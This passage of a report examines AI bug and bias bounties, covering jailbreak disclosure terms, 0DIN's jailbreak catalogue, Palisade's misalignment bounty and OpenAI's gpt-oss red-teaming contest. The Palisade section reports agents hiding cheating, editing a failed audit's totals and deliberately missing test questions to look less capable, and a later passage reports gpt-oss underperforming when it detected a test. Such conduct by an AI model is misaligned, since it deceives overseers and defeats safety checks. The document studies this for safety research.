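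A developer could avoid both problems by setting different limits for different kinds of information. After 90 days, for example, participants could say they had found a jailbreak, which model it affected, how serious it was and how the company had responded. They could publish the technique once it no longer worked on any major model, and dangerous answers would stay secret permanently. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide on requests for more time.

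Developers could also publish the number of reports at each severity level and the time taken to fix them, without revealing any techniques. But if only the developer may discuss severity publicly, nobody can challenge its ratings. Participants need the same freedom, even though they will sometimes be wrong about severity, as requilence was.

Every NDA could let participants report flaws that affect several models to one trusted recipient outside the company. The recipient could test a reported jailbreak on other models and warn their developers without telling the public. Participants would not have to guess which models were vulnerable or break a contract to find out.

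A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally, but every organization that receives a report still has a copy. If ten organizations each had a 1% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, sending the report to one well-protected recipient would be safer than sending it to many.

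The effects of present NDAs, good or bad, are hard to judge because the NDAs hide most of the evidence. If a developer accepts 100 reports, fixes 60 within three months, leaves 40 unfixed for over a year, and allows publication only after a fix, the early public record will consist entirely of quick repairs. Public complaints come mostly from people like Leitschuh, who refused the terms. A developer that believes its NDAs prevent harm could disclose how many requests to publish it has refused without helping anyone make a weapon.

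## Bounties run or paid for by third parties and governments

A developer can demand secrecy and judge reports itself because it supplies the money and the access to its model. Since 2021, a few programs have tried other arrangements. Some got their money from a nonprofit, a government department or a security business. Others used the developer's money but brought in outside judges, or paid for flaws that ordinary bounties exclude. Most were short contests with small prizes, so they are better evidence of what such programs attract than of whether such programs make AI safer.

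### Twitter's bias contest

In 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's automatic photo cropping was racially biased. The company tested its cropping model, found racial and gender bias, and moved away from the technique in May 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Later in 2021, it ran a bounty that offered $7,000 in prizes to outsiders who could find harms it had missed. Participants received the model and the code that turned its predictions into crops, and had one week to look for harms (Twitter, 2021).

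Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, said the hardest part was writing a scoring rubric, because researchers had catalogued many kinds of bias without putting a value on each. The rubric gave each type of harm a base score and multiplied it by factors such as severity, the number of people harmed and the strength of the evidence. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* recounts that the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that studies harm from AI, objected that scoring by the number of people harmed would discourage searches for biases against small groups, such as transgender users. The automated bias bounty that Globus-Harris and colleagues designed has the same weakness.

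About 30 participants entered, and four judges from AI and security graded their work. One judge, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security at the time, so the panel was not entirely independent.

The winning entry found that the model favored slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features. Other entries found bias against people with white or gray hair and a preference for Latin script over Arabic. According to 9to5Mac, the model also favored emoji with lighter skin. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that Chowdhury presented the results at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

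Twitter had already stopped using the model for most purposes, so there was little left to repair. Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated systems, called it a "relatively unimportant algorithm" and pointed out that the systems that choose posts and target advertisements stayed closed. The contest therefore tested judging and publication well, but it did not test whether a company will pay people to find bias in a product it depends on. Twitter has not held another public contest of this kind.

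### Bias bounties after Twitter

The Algorithmic Justice League studied Twitter's contest and many security bounties for its report *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*. The report lists seven choices every organizer makes: whether the target has agreed to take part, how to pay participants, when they may publish, who may enter, who manages the program, how long it lasts, and how much of the system participants can see. The first choice matters most for independence. A bounty can accept reports about companies that haven't agreed to take part, but its participants then need more legal protection.

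The Algorithmic Justice League's report also found that bounty platforms' funding tends to bias their decisions toward the companies that pay them, for instance on whether a submitted report can become public. Hiring a platform therefore does not guarantee independent judgment.

Few organizations have put these ideas into practice. A November 2024 search reported in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* found five programs, all in the United States.

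| Program | Prize money | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | $7,000 | Demonstrate harms in an image-cropping model |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | $16,000 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | $24,000 | Get a language model to discriminate |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | About $10,000 for each of three contests | Improve test data, detect extremist images, or choose sites for planting trees |
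| Bugcrowd, from 2024 | Set by each client | Find bias in the client's model, in private |

The Defense Department's contest is the most interesting of these because the sponsor was a potential user of the model rather than its developer. A user has good reason to want to learn about a product's flaws before relying on it. The department worked with Bugcrowd and ConductorAI and opened the contest to anyone in the United States. Participants chatted with an open-source language model and looked for discrimination that would matter in military work. Congress had already told the department, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, to develop a bug bounty for the AI models it adopts.

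The top three participants shared $16,000, which left enough to pay $250 each to 32 people who passed the qualifying stage. This was fairer to newcomers than offering only a few large prizes. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women. The model also tended to treat senior officers as men and often replied "yes, sir!" The department said it would hold a second contest, but the review found no evidence of one and mentions no change to the model.

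Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that Chowdhury leads, changed what counts as a finding more than any other organizer. In its first contest, beginners looked for gaps in a set of test questions and wrote new prompts to fill them. Staff graded the prompts on how many bad answers they produced and how varied the prompts were. A later contest, with the Indian Forest Service, had a prize category for essays about fairness in choosing where to plant trees. Participants mostly worked on datasets, so they needed nothing from an AI developer, but there was also no developer's product to fix afterward.

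These contests aimed to attract people whom security bounties miss, but most winners had backgrounds in AI, engineering or data science, even in contests that required no coding. The review also describes a workshop where queer participants discussed bias bounties. They worried that a company judging bias in its own product has a conflict of interest, and that taking part could expose someone's identity. The workshop's organizers concluded that the affected communities should own the bounties.

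The research firm Forrester predicted that many large companies would offer similar bounties in 2022. By late 2024, Twitter was still the only company in the review to have held one for its own AI. A bias bounty can look like an admission of guilt, and a serious finding might force a company to retrain or withdraw a product. The people a biased model harms are often not paying customers, so the company has less reason to take that risk.

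### 0DIN, a business built on other companies' jailbreaks

Mozilla's 0DIN needs no such consent. It pays outsiders for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data in many companies' models, with rewards that depend on severity and impact. It also sells a platform that detects vulnerabilities and a scanner that tests models against known attacks, so a jailbreak it buys can become part of a commercial product.

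0DIN has an advantage over a developer's own bounty because it can try each jailbreak on every major model without asking competitors to share their reports.

0DIN showed how this works on June 16, 2026, four days after Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5. It had run its whole catalog against the model within hours of release and found 11 working jailbreaks without new research. The company called 11 a minimum and predicted that its researchers would find more once access returned.

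The fall from 130 to 11 over three models is encouraging, but it measures resistance only to old attacks. If a developer trains its models on jailbreaks it already knows about, the count will fall even if new ones are no harder to find. 0DIN did not give the catalog's size, so outsiders cannot convert the counts into success rates, and it did not say whether Anthropic already knew about the 11. It did credit Anthropic with real progress, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers might have left out.

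0DIN has its own conflict of interest. Like a developer, it saves money by rating a jailbreak low when it pays the hunter, but it gains by making the same jailbreak sound serious when it advertises its scanner. If 0DIN published the severity rating that set the payment, outsiders could check whether it matches the advertising. 0DIN also depends on jailbreaks that keep working, since a scanner that used only obsolete ones would find nothing, and it cannot fix developers' models itself.

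### Palisade's bounty for misbehaving agents

Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, ran a bounty from August 5 to September 9, 2025 that paid for examples of AI agents misbehaving without an attacker. The large developers' rules mostly omit this kind of misbehavior. Each entrant supplied a task for an AI agent and a sealed software environment in which to run it.

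*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes totaling $3,750. One prize was $1,000, three were $500 and five were $250. Palisade tested each entry by running an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, then used a language model to search the logs for misbehavior. People reviewed the examples and chose the winners.

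In the top entry, an agent that had to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to solve it instead. When the game detected this, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded the cheating. In another entry, an agent auditing financial transactions failed a check because it had flagged too few. It then loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction and edited the total in its report. When asked later how it had done the work, it declined to explain.

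A third winning entry showed a model hiding its abilities. The agent took two tests, and according to the files, a score of nine or ten on the second would mark the model as too dangerous to release. The agent worked out all the right answers, noted that it needed to score eight or below, and got two questions wrong on purpose.

Turtayev and colleagues describe the nine winners but not the other 286 entries, so readers have to infer from the procedure why most failed. The judges had eight criteria. For example, the behavior had to be new, do real harm, arise without contrived prompting, and be clear to a non-expert. If an average entry had a 65% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, only about 3% would meet all eight, which is the share that won. The rerun could also eliminate entries, since an agent that misbehaves in 30% of runs will usually behave well in any single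 test. Some good entries may also have lost because Palisade rewarded only the most compelling.

The winning submissions show that such behavior is possible but don't establish how common it is, because entrants could adjust a scenario until the agent misbehaved. Palisade did not test whether small changes in the wording would have stopped the misbehavior, but it published the submissions, so others can run those tests.

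Palisade couldn't retrain o3, and repair wasn't its main aim. The first of the eight criteria was "viral potential", meaning that a case should capture public attention. Palisade relies on donations, which a charitable fund was matching up to $1.1 million, and it briefs politicians on the dangers of AI. It gains attention, and perhaps donors, when a finding looks alarming, whereas a developer saves money and embarrassment when a finding looks minor. Palisade's open data and reruns are a partial safeguard, because a skeptic can examine each case without trusting the sponsor.

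Any sponsor also shapes the results through its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had an AI system attack five open-weight models 22,500 times, using 45 versions of instructions from real exercises. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. People may respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. Still, a sponsor that isn't bound by the developer's scope has to write its own, and entrants who read "viral potential" in the instructions will look for dramatic flaws before harms that develop slowly.

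### OpenAI's open-weight contest

On the day Palisade's bounty opened, OpenAI released two open-weight models and offered $500,000 for flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. The model can run on most laptops with enough memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, as MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports.

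OpenAI paid for the prizes but gave up some control over who won them. Four of the seven judges came from outside the company, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had also promised $50,000 to each of ten winners, so rejecting a good entry would not have saved it money. The judges could still have favored findings that embarrassed OpenAI less, but a judge employed by a competitor had no obvious reason to do so.

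Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the prizes were for "novel" vulnerabilities. Rewarding novelty makes sense for learning something new, but a familiar weakness could earn no prize even if it was serious and unrepaired.

Participants could publish their work, unlike those in OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks. Fifteen teams presented theirs at a closing symposium. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the participant ndurner, reports that a jailbreak by Charles Ye and a teammate also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. To work out why the jailbreak succeeded, the pair measured activity inside the open model, which outsiders cannot do with a closed one. ndurner's own entry included evidence that the open model performed worse on purpose when it detected a test.

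The jailbreak that also worked on o4-mini is the best argument for such a contest, because it shows that outsiders can study OpenAI's open model to find weaknesses that the company's main products share. OpenAI could not recall the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people had downloaded, but it could still change o4-mini, which runs on its own servers.

Winning also had commercial value. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, used its top-ten finish to promote its platform. Contests with public results can attract companies that want publicity as well as people who want the money. About 590 entries won no main prize, and many of those teams had little else to gain from entering.

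### What a report can change when copies cannot be patched

A report of a flaw in an open-weight model can help when whoever is running a copy wants the flaw fixed. Suppose the publisher of detective novels builds its chatbot on such a model. If it learns about a jailbreak that reveals endings, it can add a filter or switch to a newer version. The same is true of a company whose agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. Warnings can protect these users even if the original developer does nothing.

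Someone who downloads the model to get help with a weapon won't install the filter. They don't need a jailbreak either, because anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing. A large prize for jailbreaks of an open-weight model would therefore do little to prevent deliberate misuse of the copies already in circulation.

That danger is best checked before release. OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from the training data of its gpt-oss models. It also tested how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine, including adding a dataset of flawed biology procedures to the retraining. A review at that stage can still lead to changes in the tests and, in principle, stop the release, but the $500,000 contest opened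 on release day, too late for either.

An earlier contest tried a different repair, correcting what the developer told users. At DEF CON in August 2024, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI offered $10,000 for flaws in OLMo, its open language model. The 495 participants sent 200 reports and earned $7,400 (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A report counted if it showed that the model fell short of its published documentation. Staff from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, and volunteers were available to argue the participants' side.

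Most reports failed at the first check. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic problem. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that a model that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in 100 tries, so a single failure is weak evidence of a systematic problem.

The judges changed the rewards after half a day. They offered $500 for evidence strong enough to change the documentation and $50 for a single interesting prompt. Within hours they had paid more than 20 of the $50 rewards, mostly for jailbreaks, which participants could mass-produce. They then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. One security engineer was frustrated by this change and by the judges' refusal of his single examples, but he learned to build statistical arguments and left with $2,350. The small rewards kept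 him going long enough to learn, which suggests that a bounty can teach people to produce better evidence if someone is there to talk to them.

Bounties usually pay for examples of flaws rather than measurements of how often they occur, and this approach addressed that problem unusually well. The organizers logged every prompt, so nobody could hide failed attempts. But it required judges in the same room as the participants, which few developers could provide for thousands of strangers.

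The repair also had limits. OLMo's documentation could be read as endorsing its use for legal advice, but one participant showed that the model readily gave such advice and invented some of it. The institute changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. A careful company planning a legal chatbot would now know not to use OLMo, but the model will still answer a tenant who asks about an eviction. If every disclaimer counts as a fix, a developer can keep ruling out uses instead of improving the model, until the documentation supports almost none.

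### Who would pay when the developer will not

Developers of open-weight models have less reason than other developers to pay for bounties. They often earn nothing from each copy, and they can't fix copies people have already downloaded. The companies that build products on these models have more to lose, but each would like the others to pay. Suppose 20 companies use the same model and a flaw would cost each $10,000. None would offer a $50,000 bounty alone, although finding the flaw would save the group $200,000.

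A shared fund would solve this if enough AI developers joined. The Internet Bug Bounty did something similar for widely used software, until it had more reports than volunteers could fix. Reflection and other AI developers are jointly paying for Gray Swan's latest prompt injection bounty. Pooling money also weakens each company's control over the results, especially if the fund appoints the judges. However, if the fund belongs only to developers, they will probably avoid the flaws that embarrass all of them.

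The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Algorithmic Justice League's "Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty", a platform where people could report harms from AI. The project later changed its name and expanded to explore audits, education and other ways of reporting harm alongside bounties.

*AI Safety Bounties*, a Rethink Priorities report on how to run bounty programs, is cautious about their benefits. It expects vivid examples of danger, some talented recruits, and "a small number of novel insights". It treats bounties as a backup to expert testing and warns that organizing one takes time from people who could be doing other safety work. It adds that a bounty could make things worse if a developer requires secrecy, because some hunters would have explored the model and published their findings without the bounty.

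Governments have mostly given advice and run occasional contests. Britain's guidance on automated decisions and the US standards agency, NIST, have both recommended bias bounties, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*. The Defense Department paid for a bias bounty, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped run Gray Swan's large contest in 2025. Both events had closing dates, whereas a standing public bounty would need continued funding for reviewers after the publicity faded.

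Public money is easiest to justify where most of the harm falls on people outside the AI company, as in an epidemic. But governments also have conflicts of interest. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep a working jailbreak for its own use, which is a reason to be wary of CNAS's proposal to give the National Security Agency a role in assessing jailbreaks. A government might also treat a company it buys from too leniently, or one it dislikes too harshly.

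### What independence costs

Testers in an independent program usually have to attack the same product that the public uses. Testers who cooperate with the developer can get much more access. OpenAI built special configurations of its system for Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers then sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product and others to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI has also given outside laboratories early versions of GPT-5 to test. None of the independent bounties gave testers this kind of access to a closed model or could make a developer act on a report.

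A government could pay for a bounty and appoint the judges while the developer gave access and fixed the flaws. But the developer might refuse or withdraw after an embarrassing result, unless the law required it to take part. Avin and colleagues suggested a similar division of labor for audits, in which an outsider sees confidential information and publishes only a summary. A bounty's judges could do the same for a disputed jailbreak, and could check the developer's logs without revealing users' conversations.

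Independent buyers also collect dangerous material. Suppose a public program buys 100 jailbreaks a year and developers block 80 of them within the year. After three years, up to 60 might still work. If the program bought jailbreaks of open-weight models instead, all 300 would still work on the copies people had kept. The program's collection would be more attractive to a thief than any one developer's because it would cover many companies' models. The program could limit the damage from a theft by deleting techniques once it had confirmed their severity and warned the developers, but then it could not retest new models the way 0DIN does.

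The risk is much smaller for other flaws, such as a photo-cropping model that prefers young faces, a military chatbot that assumes officers are men, or an agent that cheated at a puzzle. Knowing about these flaws doesn't make anyone more dangerous, so sponsors can publish the findings in full, and outsiders can check them without special access. The largest developers also offer little or no money for such flaws, so a sponsor with $10,000 can achieve more by paying for these findings than by adding to a $50,000 prize for biological jailbreaks.
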